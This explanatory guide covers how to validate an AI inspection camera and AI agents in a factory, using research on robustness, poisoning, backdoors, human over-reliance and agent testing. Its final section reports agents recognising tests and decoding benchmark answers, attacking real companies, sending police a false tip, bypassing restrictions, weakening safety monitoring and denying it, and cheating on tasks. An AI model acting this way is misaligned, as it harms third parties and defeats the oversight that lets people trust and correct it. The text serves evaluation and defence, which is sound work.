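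Cullen and colleagues also stress that a certified answer may be wrong. A camera that passed every part would qualify for a certificate on every photograph, because no change to the pixels could alter its answer. If an attacker has already altered a photograph, the certificate may cover the resulting wrong answer. Certificates can also help attackers by showing them which changes would fail, so the factory should keep them private. The useful figure to ask a supplier for is the share of test parts that the camera both classifies correctly and certifies at a stated distance.

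*Is Certifying $\ell_p$ Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (2023) defends certification as a minimum requirement for security-critical uses and as a way out of the cycle in which each new defence invites a new attack. Both positions seem right to me. A certificate rules out every attack within the distance it covers, which no amount of adaptive testing could do, but someone trying to get a cracked part past a camera would rarely need to stay within that distance.

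Certificates also exist against attackers who can add to the training data. One method, listed by Vassilev and colleagues, divides the training photographs into separate groups, trains a model on each, and lets the models vote. If a fixed rule assigns each photograph to one group, an added photograph can affect only one model. Suppose 50 models vote 40 to 10 to reject a part. Even if an attacker had added 14 photographs and each had reversed one model's vote, the models would still reject the part by 26 to 24. However, each model learns from only a fiftieth of the data, which may make all of them less accurate.

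### Exercises that begin with a breach

A factory can also assume that an attack has worked and test what happens next, without knowing how an intruder would get in. Testers alter a component from the threat model as an intruder would, then measure how long it takes anyone to notice, how much damage occurs in the meantime, and how long it takes to restore a version the factory trusts.

Researchers have done part of this on SWaT, a small working water-treatment plant in Singapore built for security research. *Attack Pattern Mining to Discover Hidden Threats to Industrial Control Systems* (2025) used software to generate attack patterns and launched 24 of them, chosen at random, on the running plant. One made the level in the raw-water tank rise continuously, and the researchers stopped it after two minutes because the tank might have overflowed. Another switched on a pump that added chemicals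 when no water was flowing, which could have made the water unsafe to drink. A few patterns matched the plant's normal behaviour, so they were not attacks.

The random choice makes this better evidence than a demonstration of the most dramatic attacks. But the researchers kept each attack short to save time and avoid a serious fault, so the exercise shows more about how damage begins than about how far it could go.

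SWaT has also produced recordings for testing software that detects attacks. *SRLR* (2025) describes a set from 51 sensors and actuators, covering seven days of normal operation and four days during which attackers tampered with the values. About 12% of the 449,919 test readings come from attacks, so overall accuracy is as uninformative here as it is for the camera. A factory should instead measure the time from the start of each attack to the first alarm, because damage accumulates until then.

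An intruder may also falsify the evidence that would raise an alarm. *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants* (2025) models an attack on a plant that adds fluoride to water. The attacker controls both the commands to the equipment and the readings that come back, and so can change the process while the operators see normal values. Similarly, if an intruder controls the computer that runs the inspection camera, that computer's log of rejected parts cannot be trusted. The exercise should include a case in which the camera's reports show nothing wrong and only an outside check can reveal the problem.

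The testers could raise the camera's decision threshold one evening without telling the operators, so that every part passes. They would hold back all parts made during the exercise until someone had inspected them by another method. If the factory runs 20 known defective parts through the camera every morning, staff should notice the change within a day, after about 100 defective parts have passed. This check would not detect a backdoor that responds to an ink dot, because the known parts have no dot, or an intruder who restored the threshold before the check each morning.

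Recovery can take longer than detection. Brintrup and colleagues note that factory robots are hard to update or scan for viruses because stopping them is expensive, and cameras built into the same line may share the problem. The factory may also be unable to repair its model. Reese and colleagues conclude that removing a backdoor without harming a model's normal performance remains an unsolved problem, and that defenders can't be certain a treated model is clean. The exercise should therefore measure how long it takes to install a trusted earlier version or switch to manual inspection, and leave the rules for stopping the line to a separate plan.

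### Limiting damage without knowing the attack

None of this testing proves the camera is secure. Nasr and colleagues accept that tests in general have this limit, and that an evaluation can at best show that testers tried hard to break a defence and failed. Withheld attacks are limited to those the testers can imagine, adaptive testers run out of time, and a breach exercise covers only the components that someone thought to compromise.

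A factory can limit the consequences of an attack without knowing what the attack will be. If staff check a random share $f$ of the parts that the camera passes by hand, each bad part among them has a chance $f$ of being checked, whatever made the camera pass it. By the same arithmetic as the rule of three, the chance that $m$ bad parts all escape the check falls to 5% when $m$ is about $3/f$.

If the staff check 50 of roughly 10,000 parts a day, $f$ is 0.5%, so they have a 95% chance of finding a bad part before about 600 have passed. If the intruder has raised the threshold and 100 defective parts pass each day, it takes six days for 600 to pass. If a backdoor lets through ten a day, it takes 60 days. At the earlier cost of $500 per missed defect, the loss would be about $300,000 in either case. Checking 500 parts a day would reduce it to about $30,000.

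I find this reply convincing for ordinary defects, but the limit depends on assumptions that an attacker may try to break. It assumes that no attacker can predict or influence which parts the staff check. The staff must also recognise the defect, and they might not if the disguise fools people as well as the camera. Finally, they must treat the first defect they find as a possible attack instead of a routine miss. When the camera works normally, about one passed part in 9,400 is defective, so 50 checks a day would find one only about every 190 days.

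These assumptions are easier to test than the claim that no attack exists. The factory can slip disguised defective parts into the hand-checked sample and see whether the staff find them, and it can try to change the sampling list from a compromised operator account. But the calculation limits only the number of bad parts, not the loss from a stolen model. Even 600 bad parts is far too many if the defect is a crack that could injure someone. The factory would then need a second inspection of every part, using equipment and passwords that an intruder in the camera's system could not reach.

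## Testing the system together with the people who use it

In many factories an inspector looks at each part the camera flags and decides whether to scrap it. Which parts reach customers depends on both the camera and the inspector, so the factory needs to validate them together.

Suppose the camera misses 1% of defective parts and falsely rejects 5% of good ones. On a day with 100 defective and 9,900 good parts, it flags 99 defective parts and 495 good ones. If the inspector wrongly clears 10% of the 99 defective parts, another 9.9 leave the factory, and the miss rate rises from 1% for the camera alone to 10.9% for the camera and inspector together.

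More generally, let $m$ be the camera's miss rate and $c$ the share of flagged defective parts that the inspector clears. Let $a$ be the share of the camera's misses that the inspector also misses. The miss rate of the pair is

$$m_{\text{pair}} = (1-m)\,c + m\,a$$

An inspector who sees only flagged parts can't catch anything the camera passed, so $a = 1$. To keep the pair within the factory's 2% limit, $c$ must stay below about 1%, which is about one flagged defective part a day. The earlier estimate of $2 per false reject included a worker's second look at the part but not the defective parts that worker would clear by mistake. At $500 each, 9.9 of them cost $4,950 a day, more than twice the whole budget for errors.

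### An experiment with factory inspectors

In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) measured how well workers at a Siemens factory inspected circuit boards with help from an AI system. They analysed the decisions of 48 workers, who each judged 200 photographs, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a quality score from the AI and knew that a score below 90 suggested a defect. A randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap marking the area the AI flagged as suspicious.

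| | Defective boards found | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 92.9% | 95.6% |
| Workers who saw the score | 82.0% | 88.6% |
| Workers who saw the score and heatmap | 93.0% | 96.3% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of defective boards rejected and the share of good boards approved.

The AI alone found 26 of the 28 defective boards. Workers who saw only the score missed about five each on average. The AI missed only two, so the workers must have cleared at least three of the 26 boards it had flagged correctly, or about 12%. The 10% in the example above is therefore realistic.

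Workers with the heatmap missed about two boards each and took no longer to decide. They also overruled 96.9% of the AI's wrong predictions, compared with 86.4% for workers who saw only the score. However, the reported rates imply that the AI was wrong about only five of the 200 boards, which weakens this comparison. The experiment also had no group working without AI, so it can't show whether the score alone improved or worsened workers' performance.

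When Senoner and colleagues repeated the experiment with 113 radiologists looking for lung lesions, heatmaps were less helpful against wrong advice. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.1% to 83.8% with the heatmap, but radiologists who had it overruled 50.8% of wrong predictions, compared with 57.7% for those without it. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes another medical experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations didn't remove the effect. A factory that adds a heatmap should therefore test it on cases where the camera is wrong.

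### Over-reliance

People who rely too heavily on automation may follow its wrong advice or overlook a problem that it didn't flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls the first an error of commission and the second an error of omission.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews Dratsch and colleagues' test of commission errors. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 79.7% of the time when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

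For omission errors, Sánchez cites a study of ten breast-screening readers in Britain's National Health Service. On cancers that the AI failed to mark, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked without AI and 39% when they worked with it. In the formula above, $a$ would rise from 29% to 61%. An inspector who sees every part, with the camera's marks on a screen, could similarly miss more of the defects that the camera fails to mark.

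In the kitchen-appliance pilot described in *AI-Driven Collaborative Assembly Line Inspection*, engineers accepted a defect detector with about 85% accuracy because an operator would check every flagged region. This check corrects false alarms but doesn't catch defects in regions the detector fails to flag. With the new system, operators looked at the product 82% fewer times during inspection, and the factory cut the station's staff from three to one. Inspection became faster and less mentally demanding, but the paper gives no miss rate for the operator and detector together.

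Both mammography experiments contained far more AI errors than a good system would make in use, and studies in other settings have found less harm. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) reports a trial in which the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting an AI error. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), also about pathology, found an automation bias rate of roughly 7%. In *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023), wrong advice offset some of the gains from correct advice, but participants showed little sign of over-reliance. These results vary too much for a factory to assume that a published rate applies to its own system.

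More convincing advice can also make people less likely to resist wrong advice. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6% with a language model. When the model's answer came with a citation that supported it, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%. Physicians who had been right resisted wrong advice 35% of the time, down from 92%.

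Supporting citations were associated with a gain of 43 percentage points in accuracy when the model corrected a physician's mistake, and a loss of 57 points when it contradicted a correct answer. They would therefore raise overall accuracy only if the model corrected mistakes at least 1.3 times as often as it contradicted correct answers. Even this is uncertain, because the physicians themselves judged which citations were supportive, and the supported answers may have differed in other ways.

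Asking people to decide before they see the AI's recommendation reduces over-reliance, according to *Trusting the Tool*. An inspector could work this way for a sample of flagged parts. Training alone may not be enough. Sánchez describes a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice still reasoned less accurately than those who didn't. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so the course may have helped somewhat.

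### False alarms and workarounds

Five out of six parts that the camera flags are good, so an inspector may start clearing flagged parts out of habit. This is known as alarm fatigue.

Hundreds of American hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns staff that a patient may have a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Sánchez cites a later check of 38,455 hospital stays, in which about 88% of the alerts were false and the model missed two-thirds of the cases. So many false alerts create the conditions for alarm fatigue, but the check did not measure how often staff ignored alerts.

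Because of alarm fatigue, a camera that does worse alone can do better with an inspector. Suppose engineers raise the threshold so that the camera misses 3% of defective parts instead of 1% but makes far fewer false rejects. If the inspector then pays more attention and clears only 2% of flagged defective parts instead of 10%, the pair misses $0.97 \times 2\% + 3\% = 4.9\%$, less than half the earlier 10.9%. Neither threshold brings the pair within the 2% limit, but a test of the camera alone would have favoured the lower threshold, at which the pair misses more defective parts.

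People may also avoid doing the task properly. Of the 56 people who took part at Siemens, Senoner and colleagues excluded two who approved every board, which they called "obvious misbehavior", and six who ran out of time. The conclusions held when the researchers included all eight. But a factory can't exclude such people from its production line. If two of 56 inspectors approved everything and handled an equal share of the parts, they alone would raise $c$ to 3.6%, more than three times what the 2% limit allows.

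### Loss of skill

If the camera breaks down, the factory will have to rely on inspectors who may be out of practice. The best-known evidence of such skill loss comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that began using AI in late 2021. The centres used the AI on some days but not on others.

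In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months afterwards, the rate was 22.4% among the 648 patients they examined without AI, a fall of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

This was a before-and-after comparison, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. The centres also performed almost twice as many colonoscopies in the second period, largely because Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed up appointments. A heavier workload or a different mix of patients could therefore explain part of the fall, although it remained after adjusting for age and sex. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a commentary on a different study, by Okumura and colleagues, calls that study's result reassuring. Yuichi Mori, who co-wrote the Polish study, told Scientific American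 that more research is needed to confirm the effect and that there is no established remedy.

The study also shows how skill loss could distort a trial. With the AI on, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients. That was 2.9 percentage points higher than their unaided rate in the same months, but 3.1 points lower than their unaided rate before the AI arrived. The second difference could be due to chance. A factory should therefore measure how well its inspectors work unaided before it installs the camera. If it waits, the comparison group may already have lost some skill, which would make the camera look more useful than it is.

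### Users who leave things out

A system that depends on what people tell it can fail even when it has the right knowledge. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a trial in Nature Medicine, randomly assigned 1,298 people in Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each used a different language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine. Each person read a description of a patient, decided how urgently the patient needed care, and named the conditions that might be responsible.

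The models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average when the researchers gave them the full descriptions, but in about 69% of conversations with participants. Participants who used the models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, which was worse than the group without a language model. The models alone correctly judged how urgently to seek care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as that group.

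Information was lost both from users to models and from models to users. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16 the user began by giving only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user supplied more later. When a model did suggest a correct condition, users often left it out of their final answer. One participant deliberately withheld facts and later used them to test the model's suggestions.

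These models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues consider it unclear whether better models will close or widen the gap between a model's score alone and its score with users. Physicians have had similar difficulties. Sánchez describes a randomised trial of 50 physicians in which those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those without it 74%, while the model alone scored 92%. *AI Consilium* cites a 2026 trial in which AI improved physicians' diagnoses, but physicians with AI didn't clearly beat AI alone.

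Workers can also cause an inspection camera to make mistakes. A new employee might place a dirty part under the lens without knowing that it needs cleaning first, or hold up a coffee cup to see what happens. Both are worth including in a test, and the factory should keep the resulting photographs out of its training data. Someone who gives the camera misleading inputs to cause harm is an attacker and belongs in the threat model.

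### A trial in which the combination worked

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that tested radiologists and AI working together. The researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each examination, or to screening with AI. The AI determined whether one or two radiologists should read an examination and helped them spot suspicious areas.

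Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it. In both groups, 98.5% of women without cancer received a negative result. Sánchez adds that the radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%.

The researchers followed the women for up to two years to find interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 per 1,000 screened without it. The ratio was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. Before the trial, the researchers had set 1.20 as the highest acceptable ratio. The whole interval was below that limit but included 1, so they could conclude that AI did not increase the rate of interval cancers by more than 20%, but not that it reduced the rate.

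The detection rate depends on those interval cancers as well as on the number found at screening. With AI, the radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, which gives

$$\frac{6.4}{6.4 + 1.55} \approx 80.5\%$$

Screening found 5.0 cancers per 1,000 without AI and about 1.4 more per 1,000 with it. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would apparently not have surfaced before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm, and the trial did not measure deaths or overdiagnosis.

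Customer returns are useful in a factory for the same reason that interval cancers are useful in screening. They can reveal defects that both the camera and the inspector missed, if the factory waits long enough for faulty parts to fail.

### When people's reactions change the data

Performative prediction is the study of the feedback described in the first section, in which a model changes its own data. If cases $X$ and true answers $Y$ follow the distribution $D(\theta)$ that the model brings about, its average error in use, called the performative risk, is

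$$\text{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(X,Y,\theta)\big]$$

where $\ell$ is the penalty for each error. The model that does best on stored photographs may not have the lowest performative risk.

Suppose the camera has a strict setting that misses 1% of defective parts in the lab and a lenient one that misses 1.5%. The strict setting rejects more good parts, so the people loading the line turn 4% of the defective parts to hide the flaw from the lens, compared with 0.5% under the lenient setting. If the camera always misses a hidden flaw, the miss rate on the line is $1\% + 0.99 \times 4\% \approx 5.0\%$ for the strict setting and $1.5\% + 0.985 \times 0.5\% \approx 2.0\%$ for the lenient one.

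The table shows how each setting would score on photographs taken while either one was running.

| Setting in use when the photographs were taken | Miss rate of strict setting | Miss rate of lenient setting |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 5.0% | 5.4% |
| Lenient | 1.5% | 2.0% |

The strict setting does better in both rows. A factory that compared the settings on recorded photographs would choose the strict one, and would choose it again after every new round of data. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) uses the term "performatively stable" for a setting that, like the strict one, is the best choice on the data it produces. The lenient setting is "performatively optimal" because it has the lower miss rate when each setting faces its own data. The factory can find out that the lenient setting misses less only by running both settings on the line.

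The factory also needs to check some of the parts that the camera passes. If inspectors look only at flagged parts, flaws in the passed parts are never correctly labelled, and the next model can't learn from them. Valdrighi and colleagues prove that retraining only on such selectively labelled cases can produce a model very far from the right one, even if nobody changes their behaviour. To address this, they start with a range for how likely each unchecked case is to belong to each class, then train the model to do well under pessimistic assumptions within that range. In a simulated lending example, this worked nearly as well as having every label. Hand-checking a random sample of passed parts would narrow the range.

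### Running a user trial

The participants in a user trial should be the people who will do the work, including new staff, temporary workers and the night shift. The number of people matters as well as the number of parts, because one inspector's decisions are correlated, like the camera's results for parts from one batch. If the correlation is 0.05 and ten inspectors judge 50 defective parts each, the design effect is $1 + 49 \times 0.05 = 3.45$, so the 500 results carry as much information as about 145 independent ones. With 25 inspectors judging 20 parts each, they carry as much as about 256.

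During the test, workers should do their ordinary job at the usual speed and with the usual interruptions. At Siemens, workers had 35 minutes to judge 200 boards, which is long enough to compare two screen designs but not to reveal fatigue, new habits or lost skill. A three-month test is a reasonable starting point for the factory, since Budzyń and colleagues saw a change over that period. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre to give the doctors time to get used to the AI. The factory could likewise analyse the first week separately, but it should keep those results, because new employees will also need time to get used to the system.

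Testers can add about eight known defective parts to the line each day, or roughly 500 over 60 working days, and count how many get past both the camera and the inspector. As in the test of the camera alone, four or fewer misses in 500 would meet the 2% limit if the results were independent. If the results are correlated, the test needs more parts or, preferably, more inspectors.

The camera will make few mistakes on these parts, so the testers should also plant some errors. If inspectors see passed parts, the testers could mark one known defective part a day as good on the inspector's screen. They could also flag a few parts known to be good. They should analyse these cases separately, because the planted errors would distort the overall miss rate. If planted errors are too common, inspectors will become suspicious and check more carefully than usual. The testers should tell everyone beforehand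 that the trial includes planted parts, without saying which, and recover every defective one before shipping.

The comparison group should use the existing manual procedure. The factory could run a crossover trial, in which each inspector works some weeks with the camera and some without, in random order. This removes differences between inspectors from the comparison, but habits from one period may carry over to the next. The lung pathology trial used this design and found no significant carryover. The factory should also test everyone without the camera before the trial and at the end, to check for lost skill. It can calculate how the camera would have performed alone by comparing the camera's log with the known true answers.

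For each planted part, the record should include the camera's output, the inspector's decision, the time taken and the true answer. On a small sample, inspectors should also record a decision before they see the camera's output, to show whether the camera corrected a mistake or caused one. Observers can note behaviour the log won't capture, such as loaders turning parts or an inspector clearing a whole tray at once.

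Supervisors should not see individual test results, because people use AI differently when they know someone is judging them. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which the AI alone was 85% accurate. With its help, 24.7% of workers reached that accuracy when their reliance on it was private, compared with 18.5% when a personnel specialist could see it.

### What simulated users can replace

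Trials with people are slow and expensive, so developers often use a language model to simulate users. Bean and colleagues tested this by replacing their participants with simulated patients, which received the same descriptions and consulted the same three models. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than the real participants.

The simulated patients also predicted poorly which cases people would find difficult. For decisions about how urgently to seek care, a difference of ten percentage points between two cases in the simulation went with a difference of only two to three points among real users. For naming conditions, the simulated and real results were unrelated. The simulated patients also varied much less than people do. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and case, the ten attempts at the urgency question were either all right or all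 wrong.

Simulated users are still useful before a trial. They can hold thousands of conversations to find crashes, confusing instructions and answers that are wrong even when the user supplies every fact. For an inspection station, a program could imitate an inspector who clears 10% of the defective parts that the system flags, to check that the logs and calculations work. But the 10% would be the programmer's assumption, and only real inspectors can show whether it is right.

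## Validating AI agents that act in live systems

An inspection camera can only pass or reject a part, but an AI agent has far more options. An agent is a language model that receives a goal, chooses an action such as searching a database or sending an email, reads the result, and repeats these last two steps until it judges the job finished. The factory could give an agent the paperwork for each rejected part. The agent would then read the camera's log, book re-inspections, order replacements from suppliers and message people on the line.

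Nobody can list everything an AI agent might do in a live system. The same request can lead to different actions because the model's output is partly random. The agent's actions also change the conditions it faces next, since placing an order uses up budget and sending a message brings a reply. Engineers therefore have to reset the agent's surroundings after every test run, whereas they can test a camera's software on the same photographs repeatedly.

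Evaluators also have to grade how the agent reached its result. If a manager asks it to bring false rejects below 5%, it could raise the camera's rejection threshold, which would let more defective parts pass. A grader who checked only the false reject rate would record this as a success. NIST notes that researchers have long known that AI systems exploit loopholes in their tasks, a problem called reward hacking or cheating.

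### Why one success is weak evidence

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs completes eight independent runs in a row with probability

$$0.9^8 \approx 43\%$$

To have a 95% chance of completing all eight, it would need to succeed in 99.4% of runs.

A single successful demonstration is compatible with almost any success rate, since the 95% lower confidence bound is only 5%. Ten successes in a row raise the bound to 74%, but an agent with a 74% success rate would succeed in all of the next eight runs only 9% of the time. Showing a success rate of at least 99.4% with 95% confidence takes 468 runs without a failure.

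Published scores can hide how unreliable an agent is. Some developers count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. With eight attempts, an agent that succeeds half the time scores 99.6% on that measure, but it would get all eight right only 0.4% of the time. The 99.6% figure is useful if someone checks every attempt and keeps the best, but a factory whose agent places orders unsupervised needs the 0.4% figure.

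The average success rate also doesn't show how failures are spread across tasks. Suppose agent A succeeds 90% of the time on each of ten tasks, while agent B always succeeds on nine of them and always fails on the tenth. Both average 90%. If the factory picks one of the tasks at random and repeats it eight times, A succeeds on all eight runs 43% of the time and B does so 90% of the time. If the factory needs each of the ten tasks done once, A completes them all 35% of the time and B never does. B is probably still the better choice, because staff can take over the task it fails. To distinguish agents like these, testers have to try many tasks and repeat each one several times.

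### An agent that ran a shop

In 2025 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the testing company Andon Labs let a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The model chose the stock, set prices and dealt with customers through the office's messaging system.

Staff talked the model into handing out discount codes and giving some goods away. After one employee asked for a tungsten cube, it began stocking metal cubes and sold some below cost. It also passed up an easy profit when a customer offered $100 for six cans of a soft drink, which together cost about $15 online. It offered Anthropic employees a discount, and when one of them pointed out that they made up nearly all of its customers, it announced that it would stop. Within days it was offering discounts again, so a test on the day of the announcement would have wrongly shown that the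 problem was fixed.

In December 2025, Anthropic described a second phase in which newer models had better tools for tracking costs and customers. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared, but the agents still agreed to requests too readily. They were ready to sign a contract fixing the future price of onions until an employee pointed out that American law bans such deals.

The shop's customers learned what worked and tried it again, which can't happen in a fixed set of test conversations. Employees of an AI company probably enjoy outwitting a model more than most customers do, so the trial may overstate how often this would happen elsewhere. It is also hard to derive a failure rate from the trial, because a concession in one conversation could affect the next, making the month closer to one long run than to hundreds of independent conversations.

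Factory workers would have more practical reasons to experiment. If the agent books re-inspections sooner for messages that contain the word "urgent", workers will soon put it in most messages. Unlike a test on last year's messages, a trial of a few weeks with the real staff could reveal this.

### Models that recognise a test

Evaluation awareness means that a model recognises a test, and it matters because the model may then behave differently. Suppose the factory's agent recognises 80% of its test runs and never breaks a rule in those, but breaks one in 5% of the others. The testers will measure

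$$0.8 \times 0\% + 0.2 \times 5\% = 1\%$$

If the agent takes all of its real work to be real, the rate in use will be five times as high.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models which of 1,000 prompts and records of past conversations came from tests and which came from real use. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. Both recognised tests of agents more easily than tests of ordinary conversation.

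A model that can recognise a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a task. Anthropic reported in 2025 that Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressed suspicion that it was being tested in about 13% of the company's automated test conversations. This figure excludes any suspicion the model didn't put into words. When researchers suppressed the model's internal signals of being in a test, some kinds of misbehaviour became more common, which is more direct evidence that recognition changes behaviour.

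Some models have even identified the specific test they were taking. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a review by MIRI, an AI risk research institute, describes one example. In March 2026, Anthropic discovered that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark its question came from, then found the answers online and decoded them.

Mistaking a live system for a simulation, the opposite mistake, can do more damage. In the summer of 2026 Anthropic disclosed that models had attacked real companies during cybersecurity tests. The models had instructions to break into fictional targets in a simulation without internet access, but a wrong setting had left them connected to the internet. According to Fortune (2026), Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package to a public registry. At one point it had reasoned that the exercise must still be a simulation, because it didn't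 recognise the organisations that vouched for the websites' security. Claude Opus 4.7 reached several hundred rows of data at a real company with the same name as the fictional target, and kept attacking after it had apparent evidence that the system was real.

A mistaken belief that the setting was simulated does not fully explain these attacks. When Anthropic later edited the record of one incident to make it clearer that the model was not in a simulation, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm but still took offensive actions. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody instructs the model to carry out a cyberattack. The factory's agent would have no such instructions, but its testers could tell it to treat every system as real, so that a mistake about the setting makes it more careful.

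Developers build tests from real usage to make them harder for models to recognise. In December 2025, OpenAI described a method that takes past ChatGPT conversations, strips out identifying details, removes the final answer and has a new model write its own answer. The factory could do the same with last month's re-inspection requests. It could then mix test runs with real ones and ask several people, and another model, to tell them apart. An AUROC near 50% would mean that they had found few cues to distinguish the two.

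Testing with records of past interactions works less well for agents than for conversations. If the new agent emails a different supplier from the one in last month's record, the record contains no reply, and the testers have to invent one. Models are also getting better at spotting invented details. If a model rarely says it suspects a test, the test may be convincing or the model may have stopped mentioning its suspicions, and testers can't reliably tell which.

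### Unintended actions outside the test

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes less serious cases from evaluations and everyday work. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted sensitive forms on real websites, and bypassed restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. It also used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact.

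In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, had to invent and perform example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and sent the police a made-up tip. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the list of banned actions covered logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but the instructions "did not rule out form submissions".

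Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The website had marked the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. Because the harm was small thanks to someone else's filter, a tester should record what the agent tried to do as well as what happened as a result.

Anthropic attributes most of its cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it should stop. Impossible tasks are a useful test for this, because testers can't see whether an agent would stop if every task has a solution. For example, the factory could ask its agent to order a part from a supplier whose account is locked. The agent should respond by messaging a person.

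In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's agents left a controlled test and broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, to look for the answers to a cybersecurity evaluation, as the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026) describes. OpenAI released six reports of unexpected or concerning behaviour in September and had published 19 cases by mid-October. It then described two more in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them falsely denied it. Stokel-Walker reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* that agents also took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation.

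*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the nonprofit AI evaluator METR, includes 25 incidents that combined overreach with deception. No agent in the collection effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence, so METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every incident. OpenAI's two October cases are a reason not to count on routine monitoring always being enough, so the factory should store the agent's logs on a machine that the agent's account cannot change.

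None of these disclosures gives a failure rate for ordinary work, because companies choose what to look for and publish. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* doesn't give one either, because it collects 3,607 unverified complaints from public posts and can't count the runs in which nothing went wrong. The complaints can still help a factory choose what to test. About 43% involve an agent doing more than the user wanted and 17% involve destructive actions, while only 6% involve reward hacking. Reward hacking may be underreported, though, because users may also miss a cheat that passes the check.

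### What a cheating rate predicts for a workplace

In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that includes cheating rates for 20 models. The rate is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was asked to free up shared storage, deleted a large file another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

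OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Grok 4.7 in 50.9%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen, released within a week of each other, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs, so a buyer needs the figure for the exact model rather than for its developer.

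Suppose the factory's agent does 100 jobs a day, and one in ten offers a shortcut like those in the tracker. If the agent cheats at the published rate on those jobs and never on the others, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every 12 or 13 days and Gemini 3.8 Flash about six times a day. The difference is large enough to guide a choice between the two, but both numbers are unreliable as predictions.

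One reason is that an average over 25 scenarios can be low even if the model cheats often in one of them. A rate of 0.8% could mean that GPT-6.2 Astra cheats in 20% of the runs of a single scenario and never in the other 24. A model that always cheated in one scenario and never elsewhere would score 4%, about the same as the two Claude models. If the factory's most common job resembled that scenario, the average would greatly understate how often the model would cheat there.

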